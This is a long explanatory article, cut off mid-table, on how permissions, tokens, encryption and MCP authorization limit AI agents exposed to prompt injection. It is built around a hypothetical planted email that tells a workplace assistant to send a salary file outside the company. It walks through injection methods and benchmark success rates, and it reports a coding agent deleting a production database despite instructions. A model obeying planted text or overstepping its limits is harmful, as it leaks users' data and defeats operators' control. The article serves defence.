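# Permissions and Encryption in Generative AI Systems: What They Stop When Prompts Can Steer the Model

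## Accounts, permissions, keys and prompts in a generative AI system

A generative AI system is software that uses a machine-learning model to produce text, code or images on request. Many of these systems now also read private data and operate other software, for example to open mailboxes, search company files and send messages. They need accounts to do this, and the data's owners need ways to limit what those accounts can reach. Permissions limit what a user, service or connected tool may do, and encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key. Both are much older than language models, which create a new difficulty because they choose their next action based on text, and strangers write some of that text. A control that works well against a dishonest employee or a stolen laptop may do little against a sentence in an email that steers the model toward an unintended action.

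### The parts of the system

The large language model (LLM) at the centre of a generative AI system takes in text and puts out text. By itself, it has no account and cannot open a file. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses "agentic computing" for AI models that work on computer systems for a person by calling tools in a loop.

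The operator, usually the company that deploys the assistant, writes a *system prompt*, a text that precedes every conversation and sets out the assistant's role and rules. Search software may add *retrieved documents*, which are passages from the company's files that seem relevant to the question. *Tools* are functions such as "send a mail", and for each one the model receives a name, a description and a list of arguments. An ordinary program, the *runtime*, assembles all this text, passes it to the model and executes any tool calls in the output. The runtime also holds the *credentials*, which include passwords, keys and, most importantly, access tokens. A program presents an access token to a service to show what it is allowed to do. Each token carries one or more *scopes*, which are named permissions such as reading mail.

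*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools are in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of them take actions.

### One request, from sentence to execution

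Ana manages payroll at a company whose workplace assistant has three tools: `read_mail`, `search_documents` and `send_mail`. Her colleague Ben has written to ask for the travel policy, so she types, "Go through this morning's mail and send Ben the travel policy he asked for."

1. Ana has signed in, so the runtime knows whose session this is. Identity enters here. An encrypted connection carries her sentence from her browser to the runtime.
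2. The runtime builds the model's input from the system prompt, the three tool descriptions and Ana's sentence. It sends the result over a second encrypted connection to the company that hosts the model, along with a key that identifies Ana's employer as a customer. At the far end software decrypts the text, because the model ordinarily computes on readable data (special hardware can shield that data from the host).
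3. The model puts out a structured tool call, `read_mail(folder: "inbox", since: "today")`. This is still only text, in a format that the runtime can parse. Nobody has checked a permission for it yet.
4. The runtime parses the call and may compare it with rules of its own. If it can refuse, it is an *enforcement point*, meaning software that allows or blocks a request before it takes effect. It then attaches the access token that the mail service issued when Ana connected her mailbox, and sends the request on.
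5. The mail service verifies the token, finds the scope for reading mail and confirms that the mailbox is Ana's. It decrypts the messages on its disk and returns them in readable form.
6. The runtime adds the messages to the model's input and runs the model again. Two more calls follow. For `search_documents(query: "travel policy")` the document store checks which files Ana may open. For `send_mail(to: "Ben", attachment: "travel-policy.pdf")` the mail service looks for the scope that covers sending.

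One of this morning's messages is from a stranger. Below a few lines about an invoice, it includes a request for any assistant reading the mail to find the salary file and forward it to an address outside the company. If the model complies, it searches for the salary file and then calls `send_mail` with that file attached. Ana did sign in, the token is genuine, and its scope covers sending. The document store releases the salary file because her job entitles her to open it, and every connection is encrypted. Unless the company has added some further rule, every check works as designed and the file is still sent outside the company.

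Part of the problem is that a scope specifies so little. Surapani and colleagues point out that an ordinary scope such as `email.send` does not record the task, the permitted recipient or any limit on the content. The same scope therefore allows both the email to Ben and the email to the stranger.

### Who is asking, and what may they do?

A *principal* is a person, service or agent whose identity and rights a system can check. *Authentication* establishes which principal is making a request. *Authorization* is the decision whether that principal may perform a given operation on a given object. Ana's sign-in in step 1 is authentication, and the document store's decision about a particular file is authorization. A principal's *grant* is the set of permissions it holds.

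A request made through an agent involves several principals. Surapani and colleagues arrange them in layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the assistant, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the services that carry out the call. They conclude that a model's choice to call a tool is not an authorization decision. In their words, "the model proposes", and software outside the model must still establish who is asking and decide whether to allow the action.

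Organisations write that decision down in different ways, and three are common.

| Permission model | What decides | Example policy |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | The role the user holds | "Payroll managers may open files in the payroll folder." |
| Attribute-based | Properties of the user, the object, the action and the circumstances | "A user may open a confidential file from the same department, on a company laptop." |
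| Relationship-based | How the user is connected to the object | "A user may open a file if they own it or belong to a team it is shared with." |

All three example policies would let Ana, or an assistant acting with her rights, open the salary file. The attribute-based model is the best suited to expressing a rule against the attack, because its policies can consider circumstances such as the recipient: "Nobody may send a confidential file to an address outside the company." That rule would stop the file from reaching the stranger, but it would also stop Ana from sending figures to the firm's outside accountant, which may be part of her normal work.

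### Encryption and signatures do different jobs

Encryption transforms data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A *digital signature* is cryptographic proof that a message came from a particular signer and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not hide the message. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls on a separate machine. Each user message arrives with a code that the sender computes with a secret key from five fields: the user's identifier, the session's identifier, a hash of the message (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does), a random number used only once, and the time. The gateway computes the code itself, and if the two match, someone holding the user's key sent exactly this message. The one-time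 number and a default time window of 300 seconds stop an eavesdropper from resending the message later. The code authenticates the message but doesn't hide it, so the gateway separately encrypts the messages, tool arguments and user keys that it stores.

That keyed code resembles a digital signature, but both sides hold the same secret, so the gateway could have produced the code itself. Kodathala notes that the code would convince the gateway's operator but not an outside judge who distrusts the operator. A public-key signature would convince that judge, but it requires more key management and adds some delay.

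Neither technique determines what the assistant should do with the stranger's email. The message may arrive over an encrypted connection, with a valid signature from the stranger's own mail domain. Ana's employer then knows where it came from and that it wasn't altered, but the stranger still has no right to direct her assistant. Encrypting the salary file on disk doesn't help here either, because the document store decrypts the file for any request that passes its permission check.

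### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not intend. In the direct form, the user types something that overrides the system prompt. In the indirect form, the text is in content the model reads, and its author may have no access to the system. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The stranger's email to Ana is the same kind of attack, but more is at stake because her assistant can send files. *Untrusted content* is any text from someone with no right to direct the agent, whether or not it contains an attack.

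The cause is that a model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number. Software turns the system prompt, the tool descriptions, Ana's sentence, Ben's message and the stranger's message into this sequence, *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. The model computes a probability for each possible next token given everything before it, *P*(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). The software picks a token, appends it and repeats. Developers insert markers that show where Ana's words end and a tool's output begins, and they train models to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above third-party content. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and the ranking is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism inside the model enforces.

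SQL injection was a similar fault in older software, but it proved fixable. An attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a badly written program passes them to the database as part of its own command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and send the visitor's text separately, in a slot whose contents the database never executes. David C argues that current language models have no such slot, so this remedy isn't available and prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". The term adapts *confused deputy*, which means a program that is induced to use its rights on behalf of someone who lacks them.

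Training a model to ignore every instruction it finds in content would break much of what people want from an agent. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise an issue on a software project's website, discovers that the issue depends on another one, and sensibly summarises both. A tool's description is also outside text, and it has to change the agent's behaviour. Similarly, Ana wants the assistant to act on Ben's email, which asks for a document, but the stranger's email asks for a document too. On Christodorescu and colleagues' account, the two emails differ in where the text came from and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about where text came from.

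The same paper argues against relying on the model to block unauthorized access, even when the model is good at it. If a model correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can search for the remaining 1%, and nobody can prove in advance that a given input will be handled safely. This argument concerns what can be guaranteed, and how often attacks succeed in practice still has to be measured.

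### AgentDojo, and what its numbers mean now

Much of the measurement uses AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built at ETH Zurich and the security company Invariant Labs. It simulates four workplaces with dummy data and 74 tools. One of them, Workspace, is close to Ana's situation, with an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. Each workplace has *user tasks*, such as counting the day's appointments or paying a bill, and *injection tasks*, which are an attacker's goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. The attacker's text sits in places that an outsider could realistically control and that the agent has to read to do its job.

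Every user task in a workplace meets every attacker goal in it, and each pair makes one test case. The set has grown since the first release, as *SecOPD* (2026) reports for version 1.2.1:

| Workplace | User tasks (2024) | Attacker goals (2024) | Cases in 2024 | Cases in version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
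| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

All the growth is in Workspace. At least some of it comes from *agentdojo inspect*, a modified copy in the US government's data catalogue. That copy added attacker goals about stealing data in bulk, which the original project later adopted. Workspace cases therefore count for much more in an overall rate on the newer set than in one from 2024, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

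Each run produces three figures. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks. *Utility under attack* is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task correctly and without harmful side effects, despite the planted text. The *attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Ordinary code scores each case by checking the agent's output and the final state of the mailbox, calendar or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

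The standard attack, "Important message", is a short note that names the model and the user and instructs the model to carry out the attacker's task before the original one. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2024, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases when both names were correct and 45.8% when the note included no names. A wrong user name cut the rate to 23.2%. In the Slack workplace, where attackers control a large part of what the tools return, the success rate reached 92%.

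Those attacks are now two years old, and some 2026 models resist them without help. Kodathala ran the stock attack in the banking workplace against Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash with no added defence, and it failed in all 20 attempts on each model. Zero successes in 20 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Fable 5 completed all of the user's tasks without an attack but none when the planted text was present, so an attacker who only wanted to stop the work would have succeeded. When attacks already never succeed against a model in a test, the test can't show whether an added defence reduces their success, only whether it reduces utility.

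A low score on the stock attack does not reliably carry over to other attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 13 models in all four workplaces, with identical hostile text placed either in a tool's output or in the tool's description. In tool outputs, the text succeeded in 37.5% of cases on average. Against Gemini 3 Flash, it succeeded in only 8.8% of cases in tool outputs but 74.6% in tool descriptions. Against GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 54.9% in outputs to 6.8% in descriptions. In 35 of the 78 possible pairs of models, which model was safer depended on where the text was placed. Ana can therefore infer little about how a model will handle a hostile add-on from its good record with hostile emails.

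An injection's success also depends on the attacker's goal. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, suspected that models mostly reject requests that plainly abandon the user's task, so they wrote injections that stay close to it. Where the user wants a recurring payment of 50.0, one injected request is for 51.0 to the same account, while the standard one in that setting is for a new password. With three attempts per case, the closely related goals succeeded more often than the standard ones on all seven models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. On language tasks, injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained specifically to resist them, succeeded 3.2% of the time with standard goals and 36.7% of the time when the goal was a closely related false answer.

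Human attackers who can see what works are a harder test than any fixed list of attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 then-leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant for urgent mail, and a fake marketing message contained instructions to mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their text, which a real stranger usually cannot, so the organisers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But a stranger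 who writes to Ana's company can send the same email to every employee with an assistant, and needs only one assistant to comply.

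## Whose identity a request carries

The stranger whose planted instruction makes Ana's assistant forward the salary file has no account at her company, so the document store and the mail service process the requests under someone else's identity. That identity determines what the services allow and what their logs record. Ana identifies herself to the assistant, which must then present either its own identity or hers to each service it calls.

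### Accounts, API keys and verified users

A person usually signs in to a model through an account, using a password or passkey. A program uses an *API key*, a long secret string that identifies a customer of the company hosting the model. The host treats any program that presents the key as that customer, so anyone who steals the key can use it too. Hosts use accounts and keys for billing and usage limits, and some now also use them to decide who can use a model's more dangerous abilities.

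OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned a general release but initially limited the advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies already in a trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies.

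OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two levels of approval for wider access, Blue and Red. Approved users get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. OpenAI sets different rules for different models:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
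| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval for this model |

Individuals can normally apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key for signing in. Red is for organisations. An organisation that wants to call GPT-6 Cyber from a program needs separate approval, an API key from a project where Red is switched on, and a network address on an approved list. Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular users or projects.

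Anthropic took a narrower approach with an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access, while OpenAI was adding levels of verification to reach more defenders. A company can know 40 customers fairly well, but it knows much less about the users of a large programme, so it relies more on what its checks can establish.

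Identity checks can establish who applied and, with a security key, that someone holding the key signed in, but not what that person will do later. Daybreak's terms allow work only on systems that the user owns or has permission to test, but OpenAI may know nothing about the target when it approves the account. A genuine account could still be misused. An approved tester could attack a former employer's network, a colleague could use the tester's unlocked laptop, or an honest tester's agent could read a hostile web page and attack the wrong machine.

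OpenAI therefore adds controls that don't depend on identity. It trains Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, runs classifiers to detect misuse, and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to bypass refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions, because a model could exceed its authority even when its user is honest.

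Ana's employer could similarly enable the assistant's mail tool only for payroll staff. That would stop Ben from using the tool, but it wouldn't block the stranger, who never signs in. The stranger's text reaches the model through Ana's session, and Ana is on the approved list.

### Three ways for the assistant to act

The assistant can authenticate to the document store in three main ways: with a service account that all its users share, with Ana's own credentials, or with a token that names both Ana and the assistant.

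A *service account* belongs to a program instead of a person. Suppose the assistant uses one called `assistant-svc`. When Ana asks for the travel policy, the document store receives a request from `assistant-svc` with no dependable information about Ana. Because the account serves everyone in the company, it needs access to every file that any of them might need, including the salary file. If Ben asks for the salary file, the document store will release it even if he isn't allowed to see it, because `assistant-svc` has permission to open it. Only the runtime has dependable information that the request came from Ben, so only the runtime can refuse it. If it doesn't, the assistant is a confused deputy, even without an attacker or planted text.

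Service accounts suit software such as a nightly backup, which acts for no particular user. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper for the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that they suit agents badly. Service accounts often have broad permissions and keys that stay valid for a long time, while an agent may need access for only a few minutes. After the task ends, a copy of the key may remain in memory or a log, where a thief can find and use it.

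The assistant could instead hold *Ana's own credentials*, such as her password or the browser cookie that keeps her signed in. The document store then applies her permissions. Ben can't get the salary file through his own session, because the store checks his permissions there. But the store can't tell the assistant from Ana. If the stranger's attack succeeds, the log will show that Ana opened the salary file, and an investigator may suspect her of stealing it. The assistant may also be able to do anything else Ana can do while signed in, such as changing who can see a folder. To cut off the assistant, Ana has to change her password or end her session, which also interrupts her work.

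A *delegated token* lets the assistant act with some of Ana's rights and identifies both of them. The document store can check Ana's permissions and also apply rules to the assistant. For example, it can block the assistant from opening the payroll folder even though Ana may open it. Ana or an administrator can cancel the token without affecting her account.

| Method | Identity the document store receives | Log entry if the assistant opens the salary file | Ben asks for the file | Stranger's email reaches Ana's assistant |
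|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | `assistant-svc` | "`assistant-svc` opened salaries.xlsx" | Store releases it unless the runtime refuses | Store releases it unless the runtime refuses |
| User's credentials | Ana (or Ben, in his session) | "Ana opened salaries.xlsx" | Store refuses | Store releases it |
| Delegated token | Ana, with the assistant acting for her | "Assistant opened salaries.xlsx for Ana" | Store refuses | Store releases it unless a rule excludes the assistant |

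The delegated token gives the best record, but the stranger doesn't appear in any of these log entries. An investigator would have to connect the file request with the email the assistant read just before it. Asking the model why it opened the file isn't a reliable substitute. Silverlock points out that an attacker can use the same text to influence both the model's actions and its account of them, so the evidence has to come from software outside the model.

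### Exchanging one token for another

OAuth is the usual standard for delegated access. With OAuth, a program can act for Ana without holding her password. An *authorization server*, run by her employer or by the service itself, signs her in and issues the program an access token. An extension from 2020, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, lets the program trade one token for another that fits the next request. In Ana's case the exchange works as follows:

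1. Ana signs in to the assistant, and the runtime receives a token that identifies her. This is the *subject token*, since Ana is the person on whose behalf the assistant will act.
2. The runtime has another credential that identifies the assistant. This is the *actor token*, since the assistant will make the request.
3. The runtime sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a new one. It specifies the service it wants to call, which is the document store, and the scope it needs, which is reading files.
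4. The authorization server verifies both tokens and consults its policy on what the assistant may do for Ana. It can refuse, or it can issue a token with fewer rights than the runtime requested.
5. The runtime sends the new token to the document store with its request. The store checks the token, and then checks whether Ana may open this particular file.

The model doesn't need to receive any of these tokens. The new one has five fields that matter here:

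| Field | Value in Ana's case | What the document store checks |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ana | May Ana open this file? |
| Actor | The workplace assistant | May this agent act for Ana here? |
| Scope | Read files | Is the request a read? |
| Audience | The document store | Is the token for this service? |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue | Is the token still valid? |

The exchange doesn't automatically reduce anyone's rights. As Silverlock notes, the authorization server's policy determines what the new token contains. Under a careless policy, the server could issue a token covering every file Ana can open each time the assistant requests one. And if the new token names only Ana, the document store's log will again look as though she opened the file herself.

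A short expiry limits the damage from theft, because someone who copies a ten-minute token has at most ten minutes to use it. Another OAuth extension, DPoP, ties a token to a secret key held by the runtime. The runtime must prove with each request that it holds the key, so a copied token is useless by itself. The proof covers the web address and the type of request but not the content. Neither measure helps against the stranger's attack, because nobody steals the token. The runtime itself makes the harmful request, with the right key and before the token expires.

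The audience field prevents a different kind of misuse. Suppose the assistant also uses an outside company's travel-booking tool, and sends it a token that identifies Ana. To look up her travel allowance, the tool forwards the same token to the document store. If the store accepts it, the booking company can open any file that the token's scope and Ana's rights allow, although she only meant to let it book a trip. Anyone who breaks into the booking company can do the same. The store will log these requests as the assistant's, since nothing in the token identifies the booking tool. The store should therefore reject any token issued for another service. The booking tool then has to obtain its own token for the document store, which lets the authorization server decide what the tool may access.

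### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) builds on OAuth. The newest version listed on the project's blog is dated 28 July 2026. Many developers rely on MCP, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits.

In MCP's terms, the assistant contains a *client* and the document store is a *server*. A separate authorization server issues the tokens, although the same company may run it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out what happens when the assistant connects to the document store for the first time:

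1. The client sends a request without a token. The document store refuses it and replies with the address of a file that names its authorization server. It can also specify the scope that the request needs, such as `files:read`.
2. The client finds the authorization server and establishes its own identity there.
3. The client opens Ana's browser at the authorization server's sign-in page. Its request names the document store as the service it wants to use. Ana signs in and approves.
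4. The authorization server returns a one-time code through the browser, and the client exchanges the code for an access token. To do this it has to reveal a secret that it generated beforehand, so someone who intercepts only the code can't obtain the token.
5. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the document store checks that the token is for its own use.

The specification distinguishes between requirements and recommendations. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds several rules about tokens, and the most relevant ones from both documents are these:

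| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| The client names the service it wants a token for | Required |
| The server rejects tokens issued for other services | Required |
| The server doesn't forward the client's token to another service | Required |
| The client proves that it started the sign-in before receiving a token | Required |
| The authorization server identifies itself when it returns the code | Recommended, with a requirement expected in a future version |
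| Access tokens expire quickly | Recommended |
| The tool uses MCP authorization at all | Optional |

The rule about authorization servers identifying themselves guards against a *mix-up attack*. When a client uses several authorization servers, an attacker who controls one can try to trick the client into sending that server a code issued by an honest one. The client must compare the identity in the reply with the one it recorded at the start. The protection is incomplete for now, because the client may still proceed if the server doesn't supply its identity and hasn't announced that it will.

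These rules also don't cover a tool that runs on Ana's own laptop and exchanges text directly with the client. Such a tool is supposed to take its credentials from the computer's settings, and it may hold a long-lived key with broad rights, much like a service account.

MCP has its own rule about confused deputies. An MCP server may connect many clients to an outside service and identify itself to that service under one fixed name. The outside service can't tell the clients apart, so Ana's approval of one might let an attacker's client through. The MCP server must therefore ask for her consent to each newly registered client before it contacts the outside service. This protects Ana against a malicious program, but not against malicious text read by a program she has already approved.

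Permissions can also grow during a session. If the assistant has a token for reading files and tries to change one, the document store can reply that the scope is insufficient and specify the one it needs. A client acting for a user is then supposed to request a new token with both the scopes it requested before and the new one, so that Ana doesn't lose permissions she gave earlier. But the stranger's email could cause the assistant to attempt an action that triggers such a request. If Ana approves it without much thought, the assistant may keep the wider scope for later requests. Silverlock addresses this by fixing a maximum scope before the task starts and treating anything beyond it as a new task that needs its own approval.

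An optional extension, now stable, lets the employer decide centrally which MCP servers its staff can connect to, so Ana doesn't have to approve each connection herself. That removes one decision she might get wrong, but a permission the employer sets too broadly may apply to many employees at once.

Silverlock points out that MCP's authorization rules don't include a policy for individual tools or their arguments, such as the recipient of a message. The runtime or the tool has to enforce one.

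### The intersection rule

Three parties have a say in what the assistant may do: Ana through her own rights, whoever grants permissions to the assistant, and the operator through company policy. The delegation rule is that the assistant may take an action only if all three allow it. If *U* is the set of actions Ana may take, *A* the set in the assistant's grant and *P* the set that the operator's policy allows, the assistant's effective rights *E* are

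*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *P*

where ∩ means the actions that the sets have in common. Silverlock describes a system that works this out before each task begins. It takes an approved description of what that type of task needs, such as which tables to read, and intersects it with the rights of the person and the agent. It then applies the rules of the company and of whoever owns the data. The agent can ask for less than the result but not for more.

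Suppose that, for Ana's request, the assistant is allowed to read her mail, open files in the company-policy folder and send mail. The operator forbids sending confidential files outside the company.

| Action | Ana's rights | Assistant's grant | Operator's policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the travel policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Mail the travel policy to Ben | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
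| Open the salary file | Yes | No | Yes | Blocked |
| Mail the salary file to the stranger | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| Mail a summary of Ana's inbox to the stranger | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The rule blocks the stranger's original request at two points. A request that involves only reading and sending mail still gets through, because the task requires both and the policy covers only confidential files. The grant also has to change with the task. When Ana asks the assistant to check this month's salaries, it needs access to the salary file, and then only the operator's policy keeps that file from the stranger. How small a grant can be before it interferes with the work is a separate problem.

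The stranger's rights don't appear in the formula. If they did, the intersection would contain none of these actions, since the stranger isn't allowed to open Ana's files or direct her assistant. Surapani and colleagues account for this by distinguishing two records. One traces who passed authority to whom, from Ana to the assistant to the document store. The other traces where each piece of text came from and where it may go. They argue that the system should check both before each tool call, the first for what authority is available and the second for whether the text behind the call should be allowed to trigger its use. Subject and actor tokens supply only the first record.

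### How a chain of agents breaks the rule

An agent may hand part of its task to a *sub-agent*, which may hand part of it to another. If every agent follows the rule, rights can only stay the same or shrink along the way. With *E*₁ as the main assistant's effective rights and *A*ₖ as the grant of the *k*-th agent in the chain,

*E*ₖ = *E*ₖ₋₁ ∩ *A*ₖ

so an agent can never do more for Ana than the agent that called it. This holds only if each agent uses the rights it received. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents may have credentials of their own, along with prompts and memories that the main agent's users don't see.

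Suppose Ben, who has no access to payroll data, asks his assistant what his department spent last quarter. The stranger who emailed Ana has sent Ben the same kind of email, this time asking for salaries by name.

1. Ben's assistant has a token that names him and covers his department's budget files. It reads his mail for context, follows the planted text and adds the salaries to its task.
2. It passes the task to a finance sub-agent, which exchanges the token for a narrower one that still names Ben.
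3. The finance sub-agent calls a reporting sub-agent, which prepares company-wide figures every month. This one doesn't use Ben's token. It connects to the document store through its own service account, `reporting-svc`, which can open the entire payroll folder.
4. The document store checks `reporting-svc`, finds that it may open the salary file and releases it. The log contains no mention of Ben.
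5. The reporting sub-agent returns the salaries through the finance sub-agent to Ben's assistant, which has permission to send mail.

The assistant and the finance sub-agent used correctly limited tokens. Those limits did not prevent the leak, because the reporting sub-agent used its own broader rights instead of Ben's. In the notation above, its rights were everything open to `reporting-svc` instead of *E*₂ ∩ *A*₃. Ben could have caused the same leak by asking for the salaries, without any planted text. A narrow grant for the first agent in a chain offers little protection unless every later agent keeps to it.

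To fix this, the reporting sub-agent can exchange the token it received from the finance sub-agent for one that still names Ben as the subject. The document store would then refuse to release the salary file. The new token can also list the earlier agents in the chain, one nested inside another, so that an investigator can see which agent passed the request to which. This list doesn't restrict anything, so the document store still has to check Ben's rights, and the authorization server still has to refuse to issue a broader token. The monthly report needs the whole payroll folder, so it should run as a separate task that Ben's assistant can't start.

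Chains can also split and merge. Surapani and colleagues note that several agents may work in parallel and combine their results, which may rest on different people's rights. The problem is harder still when one assistant serves several people at once. Suppose Ana and Ben share a team channel with an assistant. Ana asks it about staff costs, and it reads the salary file on her behalf. Ben then asks a follow-up question. The salaries are still in the model's input, so the assistant can reveal them without opening the file again, and the document store never checks whether Ben is allowed to read it.

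Silverlock doesn't believe anyone can yet build a complete solution for such shared assistants. An operator can keep each person's work separate, or limit the assistant to files that everyone in the channel may open. Either choice makes the assistant less useful, and Ana could no longer discuss payroll in that channel. Silverlock cites CI-Work, a 2026 benchmark of agents in simulated office work, in which privacy violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%. Those figures suggest that operators can't rely on the model to control who sees what.

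### NIST's concept paper and what has followed

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project on these problems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests applying existing identity standards to agents, testing the results with commercial products in a laboratory, and producing a guide that organisations can follow. The paper isn't a standard, and much of it consists of questions for the public.

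It lists five areas of interest. Systems should be able to distinguish an agent from a person, decide what each agent may do, and link an agent to the user it acts for. They should also log the agent's actions under its own identity and track where its prompts and data came from. The candidate standards include OAuth and MCP, as well as SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities, and SCIM, which could create and remove agents' accounts across many systems.

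Ana's assistant fits the paper's first proposed use, agents that help staff with everyday tasks such as managing calendars. The project initially excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. It also excludes systems that only retrieve documents to answer questions, although those documents can contain planted text too.

Booth and colleagues ask how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, how to handle one party acting on behalf of another, and whether a user may see an answer that an agent combined from several sources. They also ask how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage when it happens. Identity controls can help mainly with limiting the damage.

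The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference talk about them. NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, now offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and accepts further feedback with no fixed deadline. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", a term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI. In the same month, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The concept paper had included plans to draw on NIST's advice on that subject.

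NIST has also published two articles on agent identity. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), published in August, argued that agents need the same identity foundation as people and other software. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, set out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity that investigators can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to cancel, and people should be involved when more is at stake. Its actions should go into a log it can't alter.

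The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, as Surapani and colleagues do. To stop a confused deputy, NIST calls for delegation, least privilege, separate policy and predictable access decisions together, and doesn't expect any single measure to be enough. It acknowledges that current standards and products don't fully meet all ten principles. The laboratory demonstrations and the final guide are still to come.

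## Where the permission check sits

NIST recommends keeping an agent's permissions separate from its decisions. A company that wants to do this has to choose which component applies its rules. For example, it can write the rule "only the payments team may issue refunds" in the assistant's system prompt, train the model to follow it, or have software outside the model check each refund before it takes effect. In the first two cases, the model that applies the rule also reads the text that might persuade it to break it, while outside software can decide without interpreting that text.

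### A rule in the system prompt

An operator can add a rule to a prompt in one sentence, without writing code. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the operator asks the model to comply and nothing stops it if it doesn't. In one of Baracaldo's examples, a coding agent deleted a production database after being clearly told not to change anything. Baracaldo accepts rules in prompts, since they can help the model plan, and a vague rule such as "don't flatter the user" may have no exact check to replace it. But the refund rule is precise enough for ordinary software to apply.

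Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, measured how well models follow such a rule. The test used a registry of 507 tools, modelled on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack and tagged by area, such as payments or analytics. Each of 200 tasks gave the model a role in one area and pushed it towards a tool in another. The tasks came in four groups of 50:

- Some named the forbidden operation directly.
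- Some implied it without naming it.
- Some claimed special authority, as in "I'm the CFO".
- Some began with a harmless request and followed it with a forbidden one.

Each model had between 71 and 182 tools to choose from at a time. Uppala ran every task under three conditions: with no rule, with a system prompt that listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others, and with a proxy that removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table shows how often each model selected a forbidden tool.

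| Model | No rule | Allowlist in the prompt | Proxy hides the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
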